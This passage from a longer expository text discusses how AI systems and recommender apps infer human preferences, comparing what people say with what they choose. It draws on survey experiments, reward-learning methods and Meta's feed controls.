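The main estimates are v = 0.67 and k = −37.44 for care, and v = 1.09 and k = 7.83 for heirs. A person with these preferences and $100,000 would therefore spend about $81,000 on care and leave $19,000. With $200,000, they would spend $143,000 and leave $57,000.

The next table shows how much the questions contributed. The last column follows from the estimates.

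| Data used | v for care (standard error) | v for heirs (standard error) | Share of $100,000 spent on care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth only | 0.51 (8.86) | 1.17 (1.07) | 96% |
| Answers only | 1.77 (0.18) | 1.61 (0.14) | 81% |
| Both | 0.67 (0.37) | 1.09 (0.25) | 81% |

The wealth data alone also suggest that people value care highly, but the standard error is 17 times the estimate, so the data are compatible with almost any value. In an earlier study, Lockwood attributed much of the same saving to a strong wish to leave money to heirs. Lockwood's estimates imply savings much like those that Ameriks and colleagues observed. They also imply that people with a year to live would leave far more to their heirs than the respondents said they would, a difference that wealth data could not have shown.

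In a simulation with the main estimates, people leave an average of $505,000. If the simulation removes their wish to leave money, they still leave an average of $336,000. So roughly two-thirds of what heirs receive would be money that people had saved for their own needs and not used.

The wealth data were still needed, because a model based on the answers alone predicted too little saving by the wealthier respondents and too much by the less wealthy. The method also needs a model of how people answer, since it assumes that the average answer is what someone with the estimated preferences would choose. It gives every respondent the same preferences, although their answers varied widely.

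It can be similarly unclear why people don't buy something. Few older Americans have insurance for long-term care. This may be because money is worth less to people once they need care, as some economists have concluded, or because people want insurance but dislike the policies on sale. Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues (2016), in *Late-in-Life Risks and the Under-Insurance Puzzle*, used survey questions to separate these explanations. The same group later compared demand for real policies with demand for an ideal one, and found evidence of substantial unmet demand for good insurance. Purchase records could not show this demand because no company sells the ideal policy.

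### Jobs that nobody has offered

Records of the jobs people hold are just as hard to interpret. Someone in a badly paid job with flexible hours may value the flexibility, or may have had no better offer. The job may also have attractions missing from the data, such as a short commute.

Wiswall and Zafar (2016), in *Preference for the Workplace, Investment in Human Capital, and Gender*, gave undergraduates sets of invented job offers that differed in features such as earnings and flexibility of hours, and asked for the probability that they would choose each job. Because the researchers wrote the offers, unrecorded features of real jobs could not affect the answers, and neither could employers' decisions about which students to hire.

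Suppose two jobs differ only in that one has flexible hours. A student reports a 73% chance of choosing the flexible job at equal pay, and a 50% chance if it pays $3,000 a year less. The flexibility is therefore worth $3,000 a year to them. Under the softmax rule, this holds for any σ, because σ affects the value of flexibility and the value of money in the same proportion. This measures the strength of a preference in dollars, although a dollar may be worth more to one student than to another.

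Wiswall and Zafar found that women would on average give up more pay than men for flexible and secure jobs, while men would give up more for faster growth in earnings. These preferences were related to the subjects students had chosen and the jobs they later took, and explained as much as 25% of the gap in pay between men and women. Valet, Sauer and Tolsma (2021), in *Preferences for work arrangements*, asked 5,337 people in Germany and the Netherlands to choose among three hypothetical job offers that varied in six features. Women again preferred flexible schedules more strongly than men did.

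The link between the students' answers and their real jobs is evidence that the answers at least partly reflected real preferences. It is weaker evidence that the dollar amounts are right, because the job someone takes also depends on which employers make them an offer. The invented offers were meant to avoid this problem.

### Telling a mistake from a preference

Suppose a person can choose one of three lottery tickets. The black ticket has a 20% chance of paying $10, the grey one has a 40% chance of paying $6, and the white one has a 20% chance of paying $7. The person picks black. Without the white ticket, the same person picks grey. White is worse than black, so it may have made black look good by comparison. The two choices conflict, and an observer cannot tell which was a mistake, or whether the person wants their choice to depend on a ticket they do not take.

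In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) let people settle such conflicts themselves. They tested 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students, in three stages.

1. Participants saw general rules for choosing and decided whether each rule should choose for them or whether they would rather choose for themselves. One rule said that someone who picks an option from a set of three should still pick it when one of the others is missing. Another said that someone who picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C.
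2. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. The researchers had taken these from earlier studies in which people often broke the rules.
3. Whenever a participant had broken a rule they had asked for, a screen showed them the rule next to their choices. They could change a choice, give up the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

Any decision at any stage could determine how much a participant earned, so people had a reason to take each one seriously. On average, about 85% wanted a given rule to choose for them. Only about 10% wanted its opposite, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C, so people were not just agreeing to whatever the researchers offered. But those who wanted a rule broke it about as often as those who did not. The rates were 30% and 24%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

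When participants saw the conflicts, they changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the conflict as it was in 37%. Observing more lottery choices could not have revealed that participants blamed the choice more often than the rule, because people who break a rule by mistake and people who break it on purpose can make the same choices.

The 37% are harder to interpret because they may not have minded being inconsistent, may not have understood the conflict, or may not have thought a few dollars worth the effort.

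The screen may also have pushed people towards consistency. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk (2026)*, a working paper on the same problem, points out that tests of this kind involve some "education" or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck used neutral wording and made revision equally possible in either direction. Participants were also much more willing to give up the opposite rules than the ordinary ones, which suggests they were not deferring to whatever rule was on the screen.

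In a shorter online version, however, people who scored lower on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to bring their choices into line with the rule. They may have made more careless mistakes, or the screen may have influenced them more easily.

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised choices are a better guide to what people want, because people make them with more information. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but a modest one, since each person says where they went wrong. An app could use the same method with a viewer who sets a thirty-minute limit and overrides it every night. One afternoon, it could show them the limit and the record of overrides, and ask whether they would rather change the limit or the habit.

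### Asking for reasons

If an observer knows why someone made a choice, they can predict choices that the person has never faced. Most people don't want to find a scorpion in their bedroom, but few have ever had the chance to show this by their behaviour. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives this example and argues that people value many things only as a means to other things.

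In another of the paper's examples, Miriam gets vaccinated because she wants to avoid flu, and how much she values the vaccine depends on how much she thinks it lowers her risk. An inverse reinforcement learning program might instead infer that she finds being vaccinated rewarding.

Suppose avoiding flu is worth 100 to Miriam, and she believes the vaccine will cut her risk from 10% to 4%. Being vaccinated is worth 100 × (0.10 − 0.04) = 6 to her. If she found out she was immune, it would be worth nothing. If a nasal spray could cut her risk to 1%, the spray would be worth 9 and she would prefer it. A program that had learned only that Miriam likes this vaccine would be wrong in both cases. In de Font-Reaulx's proposal, an AI would use a model of how people reason to infer connections like the one between wanting to avoid flu and wanting the vaccine. The AI could also ask Miriam why she went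 to the clinic.

A person's reasons can also show which feature they care about when two features always occur together. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, give the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a box large enough for some toys. In every comparison the person sees, the large box is red and the small one is blue, and they always prefer the attempt where the robot picks up the large box. A reward model could learn that they like red. If the robot later has to choose between a large blue box and a small red one, it may pick up the small red one.

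Their method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". A language model turns the reason into a direction in a mathematical space, and the reward model represents each attempt by the robot as a point in the same space. The method splits that representation into a part along that direction and a part at right angles to it. Training makes the first part account for the person's preference and discourages the model from using the second part to do so. The second part can still hold other information that the task requires.

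In the researchers' simulations, one cube was larger than the other, and the larger cube was always the same colour during training on a given task. The researchers then swapped the colours. The table shows how often each reward model, trained on two tasks at once, scored the attempt with the larger cube higher.

| Test with swapped colours | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up, from data on the objects' positions and properties | 60% | 82% |
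| Placing, from the same kind of data | 82% | 94% |
| Picking up, from camera images | 17% | 71% |
| Pushing, from camera images | 67% | 99% |

The model without reasons scored 17%, where guessing would score 50%, so it had mostly learned to prefer a colour. Reasons did not always help. When the researchers trained on four tasks using data on the objects, adding reasons lowered the score for pulling a cube from 91% to 86%.

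People would not have to explain every choice. With reasons for a quarter of the comparisons, the model still scored 78% on picking up a cube from object data, compared with 54% for a model trained on that task alone without reasons. The researchers could also have broken the link between size and colour by showing a large blue cube next to a small red one. Reasons are most useful when nobody has thought to show such a pair, or when no such pair exists.

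But these reasons came from a computer program and were always correct for the cube tasks. People's reasons are less reliable, as the choice blindness experiment with swapped photographs showed.

### Questions from a language model

The economists had to write their questions in advance and ask everyone the same ones, whereas a language model can write a new question in response to each answer. Li, Tamkin and colleagues call this approach *generative active task elicitation* (GATE) in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023). A person who says they like articles about tennis might follow the professional game or want to improve their own serve, and the model can ask which.

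Li and colleagues tried three styles of question. The model could make up an example and ask the person to judge it, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open one, such as what the person does in their free time and why. In their experiments, 388 people spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept as valid. Some answered questions from GPT-4. Others wrote a short description of what they wanted or, for the articles, judged existing examples.

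GPT-4 then predicted each person's verdicts on new cases. The researchers scored it by the probability it gave to the person's actual answer, and by how quickly that probability rose with each minute of questioning. The model's questions often produced more useful information than people's own descriptions or their judgements of examples. Participants also found that answering the questions took less effort, and said that the questions raised points they had not thought of. A question about layovers might have helped the traveller who asked an AI agent for the cheapest flight to Washington.

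But a model can also ask about things that don't matter to the person. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two people who ask an assistant what to do about a headache. One is pregnant and does not know she should avoid ibuprofen. The other has a marathon tomorrow and wants fast relief. The answer to a request like this can have 20 to 30 aspects, such as safety, speed, tone and medical detail, but each person cares about only two to four. If three of 25 aspects matter to someone, five questions about aspects chosen at random will miss all three about half the time.

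Their system, Pep, relies on the fact that preferences tend to go together. Before it meets a new user, it learns these connections from other users' complete profiles. It then updates its beliefs about the new user after every answer:

P(z | answers so far) ∝ P(latest answer | z) × P(z | earlier answers)

Here z stands for the type of user. Suppose half of all users are cautious. Among the cautious, 90% want safety warnings and 80% want reassurance. Among the rest, 20% want warnings and 30% want reassurance. When a new user says they want safety warnings, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50% to 82%, and the probability that they want reassurance rises from 55% to 71%, although Pep has not asked about reassurance. One version of the system chooses each question to reveal as much as possible about z. After five questions, Pep predicts the whole profile and passes it to a language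 model, which writes the answer.

Bose and colleagues compared Pep with an 8-billion-parameter language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. Training scored only the model's final answer, which made it hard for the model to learn which questions had helped. On mathematics problems, it ended up asking everyone the same questions in the same order. Across four subjects, Pep's answers matched users' stated preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the larger model, and Pep needed three to five times fewer interactions. When two users answered a question differently, Pep changed its next question in 39 to 62% of cases, compared with 0 to 28% for the larger model.

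These figures compare two ways of asking. Neither system learned from what users did, so the figures do not compare asking with watching. The users were simulated and answered according to fixed profiles, so Pep was not tested on people who were unsure or changed their minds. Pep infers the preferences it has not asked about from what similar people want, so it can be wrong about someone unusual.

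Asking badly can be worse than not asking. Bose and colleagues cite an evaluation of leading language models in which 29% of attempts to find out what users wanted led to answers that suited the users less well than generic answers did.

Even good questions take time and can be annoying. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, suggest weighing this burden against the expected value of the information, meaning how much the answer is likely to improve the recommendation. In the hotel example, asking Harriet raised the expected payoff by 8, so the question was worth asking if its burden on her was less than 8. Few questions about a ten-second clip would pass this test, but one about a month of clips might.

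Boutilier and colleagues also point out that some questions are much easier to answer than others. Someone buying a camera may have no opinion about its technical specifications but know that they want to photograph their children playing sport. A music service cannot observe how much someone enjoyed a playlist, so some recommenders regularly ask users how satisfied they are, although people may find that hard to judge as well.

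### Asking before a preference changes

A satisfaction survey comes too late for someone who would not have wanted their tastes to change. Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender ask for *preference-change consent* before showing an item likely to change what a person likes. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's contents before they watch it. An app might display, "People who start this series often become keen on true crime. Do you want to see it?"

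The proposal is untested, and it would require the app to predict the effect on this particular viewer. Suppose the series makes one viewer in ten keen on true crime and has no effect on the others. A randomised trial with surveys before and after could establish the average effect, but not which viewers those would be. If the app warned everybody, nine out of ten warnings would be unnecessary.

The app would also have to consider its recommendations together and ask Ben about the direction of his whole feed. If 200 clips contributed equally to his shift of 40 percentage points towards true crime, each added 0.2 points, too little for any single clip to seem worth a question. The app would also need to estimate how Ben's tastes would have developed otherwise. The technical remedies for manipulation require the same difficult estimate.

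If the app asked about every predicted change, people would soon accept them all without reading. To ask only about changes that matter to someone, it would already have to know something about their meta-preferences, which is what asking for consent was supposed to reveal. A general question at the start could help, such as whether the person wants to be told before the app tries to interest them in politics.

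The answer may also depend on when the app asks. Diana would refuse her AI trainer's nudges when she is tired, but she might have agreed to them that morning. The designers would have to decide which answer the app should follow.

Film classification avoids most of these difficulties because it describes what is in a film, not what the film will do to the viewer. An app could describe its clips in the same way. This would protect people less than the full proposal, since they would have to guess how a clip would affect them, but the app would not have to predict it.

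Ashton and Franklin's other suggestion, showing users the preferences the system has inferred, is also much easier to carry out. The system only has to put its current inferences into words, and it can point to the films that led to them. In their example, a recommender infers from someone's viewing that they like 1970s musicals. If the person says this is wrong, the system can treat those films as an anomaly instead of a drastic change in taste.

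But a "no" can have more than one meaning. The person may never have liked musicals, and a visiting aunt may have chosen the ones they watched. The system should then correct its belief that they like musicals. Or they may love musicals and wish they did not, in which case the belief is right but the system should stop using it to choose films. To tell these cases apart, the system would have to ask both whether the person enjoys musicals and whether they want to be shown more of them.

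## Errors in answers, and how to weigh answers against choices

Telling a recommender that you don't like musicals is observable behaviour, just as playing a musical is. The answer can have causes besides preference, such as the wording of the question, a wish to seem serious or a hurry to get to the film. An observer therefore needs a correct model of how preferences produce answers, just as they need one for choices. This is a problem for the last premise of the case against observation, that asking supplies what watching misses. Asking may also change what someone wants.

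### What distorts an answer

People often have no answer ready and work one out on the spot, so the form of the question affects the result. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) asked 173 people to choose one bet from each of a series of pairs. The two bets in each pair had about the same average payoff. In a typical pair from their research, one bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the other gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Participants later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Every time they had chosen the safer bet in a pair, 127 of them put a higher price on the riskier one. An assistant that asked these people which bet they preferred would reach the opposite conclusion from one that asked what each bet was worth to them. The economists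 Grether and Plott (1979) set out to discredit this result in *Economic Theory of Preference and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, but they found that reversals were at least as common when people played for real money.

Some people answer even when they cannot have an opinion. In *Pseudo-opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked Americans about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a side.

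Another problem with hypothetical questions is that a wrong answer has no consequences for the person giving it. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005) compared what people said they would pay with what they actually paid in 28 studies (*A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*). The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, and in some studies it was far higher. People tended to exaggerate less when asked to choose between options. If the student who seemed to value flexible hours at $3,000 a year had exaggerated by the median ratio, the true figure would be about $2,200.

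Asking for reasons can also mislead. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it. Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers' denial in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They argue that people usually examine such a row from left to right, so someone who switches to each new pair that seems no worse than the last will end up on the right without caring about position. Even so, a reward model that learned from the shoppers' reasons would reward a quality that their chosen pair did not have.

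Choice blindness affects survey answers as well as choices between photographs. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people a paper questionnaire on moral questions. As they turned the pages, a hidden slip of paper came away and reversed the meaning of two statements they had already answered. When the experimenters asked them to explain their answers, 69% failed to notice at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

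Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) did the same with political opinions in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, showing participants false versions of their own answers. Participants' attitudes moved towards the false answers, and part of the shift remained a week later. The shift was much larger among people who had to argue for the false answer than among those who only confirmed it. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. An app that shows users the interests it has inferred runs a similar risk, because some users may accept a wrong entry and then develop that interest.

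Some people know what they want but hide it. The economist Timur Kuran called this *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) measured it in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* using list experiments, in which half of the respondents see a few harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual revealing their view of it. More than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, compared with 50 to 70% in the list experiments. Longer lists can make people undercount, so part of the gap may come from the method.

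Asking people about a behaviour can also make them more likely to do it. In a small experiment during the 1984 American election, Greenwald and colleagues asked some students whether they expected to vote. Of those students, 87% voted, compared with 62% of the rest. A much larger replication by Smith, Gerber and Orlich in 2003 found no significant effect. *The Question-Behaviour Effect* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues, 2016) pooled 94 tests on many kinds of behaviour and found an average increase of 0.14 standard deviations, with smaller effects in the more careful studies. An app that asked viewers whether they planned to watch more documentaries might therefore raise viewing slightly, and its developers could mistake the increase for proof that the answers were right.

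A language model that writes its own questions could influence people more than a fixed questionnaire does. Li and colleagues looked for such an effect in their GATE experiments, in which GPT-4 interviewed people about their preferences. They compared participants who judged test cases after an interview with others who judged them after writing a description of what they wanted. About the same proportion said yes to each case in both groups. This is only mildly reassuring, because with 20 to 30 people per method and subject, a gap of 20 percentage points on a single case could be due to chance. The proportions could also match if interviews moved some people towards yes and others towards no. And people who write down what they want are answering a question too, so the comparison could not detect an effect that interviews and writing share.

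### Errors with different causes

Choices contain errors as well, so an inaccurate answer can still be useful if its errors have different causes from those of the choice. Suppose the app asks users whether they like the promoted video, which 30% of them like with promotion and 20% without. People who like it say yes 90% of the time, and the others say yes 20% of the time, perhaps to get rid of the question. With promotion, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of users say yes. Without it, 34% do. An analyst who knows these error rates can correct both figures:

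share who like it = (share who say yes − 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.2)

This gives the true shares, 30% and 20%. The click record could be explained by promotion strengthening people's preference for what was promoted, weakening it or leaving it unchanged. The survey rules out the last two explanations.

The analyst can learn more by matching each user's answer to their click. Let L stand for whether a user likes the video, M for whether the app promoted it to them, C for whether they clicked and Y for their answer. The joint model is

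P(C, Y | M) = Σ P(L | M) × P(C | L, M) × P(Y | L)

where the sum covers users who like the video and users who don't. The key assumption is that among users with the same liking and the same promotion, those who clicked are no more likely to say yes than those who did not. The last factor also leaves out M, which means that promotion does not affect how people with a given liking answer. Clicks, on the other hand, can depend on promotion to any extent. When the app promotes the video, the model gives these results:

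| | Share of users | Share of these who like the video |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked and said yes | 29% | 76% |
| Clicked and said no | 30% | 8% |
| Did not click but said yes | 12% | 44% |
| Did not click and said no | 29% | 2% |

Only 24 of the 59 users in every hundred who clicked like the video, and the answers identify most of them.

The correction fails if promotion also affects the answers. Suppose promotion raises the rate of false yeses from 20% to 30%, because users have seen the title so often that they mistake it for a favourite. Then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 48% say yes, and the corrected estimate of liking is 40% instead of the true 30%. The estimated effect of promotion on liking is 20 percentage points, twice the true effect. If promotion had changed nobody's liking, the analyst would still find an effect of 11 points.

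Clicking on a video could cause people to say they like it when they don't. Suppose half of the people who don't like a video click on it when the app promotes it. Of those who click, 40% later say they like it because they take their own click as a sign of liking. Among those who don't click, the figure stays at 20%, so the average is 30%. Clicks and answers then agree more often, but only because more people wrongly say they like a video they clicked on.

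This complicates the common practice of checking survey answers against behaviour. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a questionnaire that the Chinese company Kuaishou shows below its short videos. Users who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than usual, and dissatisfied users had engaged less. The researchers treat this agreement as evidence that the answers are valid. It does suggest that people were not answering at random, but it would also appear if some users judged their satisfaction by how long they had watched.

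The analyst also has to estimate the error rates, which is difficult when nobody knows which users really like the video. Doctors face the same problem when they have two imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed that results from two groups of patients can be enough. The groups must have different disease rates, each test must have the same error rates in both groups, and the two tests' errors must be independent of each other. Each group supplies three independent proportions, so there are six in all to estimate six unknowns: the disease rate in each group and two error rates for each test.

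An app could compare two countries where different shares of users like the video, if people in both click and answer in the same way. The equations still have a second solution, in which likers and non-likers are swapped. To rule it out, the analyst must assume that liking a video makes people more likely to say they like it. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, although few people would dispute it.

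### When an answer and a choice conflict

With promotion, 43% of users in the example either click and say no, or don't click and say yes. Russell's principles do not settle whether to believe the click or the answer. If answering is a kind of behaviour, a machine that asks questions is still learning from human behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns Russell's scheme into a game in which the robot and the person both score by the person's reward function, but only the person knows it, so the robot has to learn from what the person does. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections and comparisons, as softmax choices. An answer can be treated the same way. Its weight against a click then depends on the σ that the designers assume for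 each, which the theory does not supply.

Always trusting the answer over the click would misjudge 17 of every hundred users who see the promotion, while always trusting the click would misjudge 41. Without promotion, the two rules are almost equally good, with 18 mistakes for the answer and 20 for the click. But if 30% of the people who don't like the video said yes, trusting the answer without promotion would lead to 26 mistakes, and trusting the click would be better. So no fixed rule is best in every case, even for a single video.

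Deferring to answers also fails when a person's answers are inconsistent. One participant in the GATE experiments wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one that ended in .edu. Software that followed the written rule would have rejected the .edu address.

Deferring to choices makes more sense when the aim is to predict further choices of the same kind, as in Ellis and Huang's experiment with lotteries. It also makes more sense when people gave something up to make the choice. The Philippine savers who locked up their money gave up access to it, so their choice is better evidence of what they wanted than a tap on a clip that starts playing anyway.

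The app could also ask again and show the person the conflict, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did. Merely repeating the question would help less, because whatever distorted the first answer would probably distort the second. The app must describe the conflict accurately, because a user might defend a preference it had wrongly attributed to them, just as Hall and colleagues' participants defended answers they had never given. In the example, the app would ask 43 of every hundred users a second question, which is a lot for a ten-second clip.

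The app could instead let the stakes decide. If p is the probability that the user would like something, the app should show it when

p > loss if wrong ÷ (loss if wrong + gain if right)

Among users who did not click but said yes, p is 44%. Showing them a similar video is worthwhile if a bad video harms them less than about three-quarters as much as a good one benefits them. For someone who clicked and said no, it would have to be less than a tenth as much. By the same formula, the app should not buy either of them a year's subscription without asking first.

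Of the four rules, this one is the most defensible way to use evidence, and it includes the others as special cases. It requires estimates of gain and loss, which are themselves preferences, but designers can often work with a rough idea of how much harm a mistake would do and how easily the user could undo it.

An answer may be a decision or an instruction as well as evidence of a preference. A patient who refuses an operation is making a decision, and a surgeon who weighed the refusal against the patient's earlier visits to the clinic would have misunderstood it. When a viewer tells an app to stop showing gossip, the app's designers have to decide whether to treat this as information about the viewer's tastes or as an instruction to follow, even if the viewer would keep clicking on it.

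### Instructions to a feed

Social media companies now have to decide on a large scale how to weigh users' answers against their choices. Meta introduced its "Your Algorithm" controls for Instagram's Reels in December 2025 and extended them to the app's Feed and Explore pages in June 2026, according to Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*. In October, Meta brought the controls to Facebook, where users can say in ordinary language what they want more or less of. A large language model interprets the request, and Facebook may ask follow-up questions. Meta says that recommendations change within the same session.

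Follow-up questions address a problem that Meta had with earlier controls. Meta's *The new AI-powered feature designed to improve Feed for everyone* (2022) gives the example of someone who clicks "Show Less" on a cousin's post about a new convertible. They may want fewer posts about cars or fewer posts by the cousin. Some users liked a post and then asked for less of the same. Meta suggested that they had seen enough, but they might have liked it out of politeness or as a guilty pleasure. The clicks are the same in each case, but a follow-up question could reveal the reason for them.

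Facebook also shows users the topics it has inferred from their activity in the app and lets them add or remove topics (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*). The feature is close to what Ashton and Franklin proposed in 2022.

A survey for another video platform suggests what users might correct. In *LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026), a language model wrote labels summarising groups of videos that thousands of American users had recently watched. Each participant saw three videos from one group and rated how well the label fitted the videos and how interested they were in seeing more. Most were satisfied. The main complaints included interests inferred from occasional viewing and interests that were out of date. Only people who remembered watching the videos rated the labels, so the survey probably missed many cases where someone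 else had used the account.

Corrections have a limited effect on the feed. Trattner (2026) reports in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines users' instructions with the signals it already has. Hutchinson writes that when a user adds a topic, the system gives it extra weight for a limited period. Meta's older "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons also raised or lowered a reel's ranking score only temporarily, according to Meta's *New Ways to Discover and Personalize Facebook Reels* (2023).

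Giving a request temporary weight works well for someone who has never had the chance to watch documentaries. They ask for some, the feed shows them, and their clicks can then keep documentaries in the feed. It works badly for someone who wishes they liked documentaries but usually skips them. Once the temporary weight ends, the feed relies on their choices again and returns to the clips they were trying to leave behind, unless the system preserves the request in some other way. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* adds that the models and their input signals change frequently, so the same request may not have the same effect next year.

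Trattner, who studies news recommenders, objects to systems treating a user's instructions as one more signal. He imagines someone who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the person's feed may keep showing articles about the illness. Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated time, even if the user reads a related article in the meantime. Milder requests to "show less" could still adapt to behaviour. He also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the rest, and platforms to explain what they will show instead.

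His proposal treats a pause as a decision and a request to see less as evidence. This is sensible, because the user can end a pause at any time and loses little from a mistaken one on a feed with thousands of other clips. Some disputes would remain, since software has to classify which clips are about the illness. The proposal also gives up possible evidence from later behaviour, such as signs of a real change of mind that the user has not reported. TikTok's topic controls do not work this way. The company says they do not eliminate a subject entirely.

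People will word their requests according to what they think the system does with them, just as participants in Cen and colleagues' experiment used the like buttons according to what they thought the system did with their likes. Someone who thinks an app will give their words little weight may write "never show me politics" when they mean "less politics". Software that follows the request literally, as Trattner's rule requires, would then remove all politics.

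Threads, Meta's text-based network, creates a different incentive because its users can address the algorithm in a public post. They may ask for long articles about climate policy and keep quiet about the celebrity gossip they also want. This is a mild form of Kuran's problem. Users are likely to be less honest in public requests than in private ones, so clicks may be the better evidence. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, a directory entry on the Threads feature, points out that the main feed on every big app now consists mostly of posts from accounts that users never chose to follow. That makes instructions more important, because the accounts users follow no longer determine much of what they see.

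Most people will rarely write to their feed. In 2022 Meta received a few orders of magnitude fewer "Show More" and "Show Less" clicks than likes. Li and colleagues report that Kuaishou shows a questionnaire with about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of these questionnaires. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, so a person who watches 200 videos a day would answer at most about once every 50 days. Kuaishou's engineers keep the answers in a separate part of the model so that the far more plentiful behavioural data do not overwhelm them.

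The few who answer may also differ from everyone else. If 30% of users like the promoted video, and they are twice as likely to respond as users who don't, 46% of respondents will like it. Companies can give more weight to groups that respond less often, but this works only if the people who answer are typical of their group. Here, whether people like the video affects whether they answer, and the company doesn't know how many of those who didn't answer like it.

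To use so few answers, companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) gives the clearest figures on the results. Meta asked randomly chosen users how well the video they had just seen matched their interests. Users agreed with only 48.3% of the matches identified by Meta's earlier rules, compared with 63.2% of those identified by a model trained on the survey answers. Meta then used the model's predictions to move videos modestly up or down the ranking, and tested this on more than 10 million people. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%.

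In this test, using people's answers to choose videos made their later answers more favourable and increased their use of the app. This is good evidence that answers add information to a behavioural record. It is weaker evidence that people were better off, because Meta measured success partly with the same question whose answers the model was trained to predict. The question also left out meta-preferences. Ben, who wishes he had never started on true crime, could truthfully say that a true-crime clip matches his interests perfectly. Because the model predicts answers largely from what the main system has already learned about users and videos, it would probably give Ben the same score as Ana, who is glad of her new hobby.

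*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that several platforms found the same model made such predictions better for some types of content than others, so a correction that works for comedy may fail for news. Some surveys also ask about something closer to the company's interests than the user's. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper from Meta, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues use survey questions to measure whether people intend to come back to the platform. If Ben says he intends to come back tomorrow, his answer doesn't show whether he wants to.

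Meta's test measured the effect of survey answers, and a similar one could measure the effect of instructions. An app could randomly choose half of the users who remove a topic and keep it out of their feeds for a month, while the others' removals fade as usual. It could then ask both groups whether they want the topic back. Suppose the first group watches less but chooses to keep the topic out, while the second goes back to clicking on it and regrets doing so. The company would then know that its users' clicks and answers conflict, and would have to decide which to act on.
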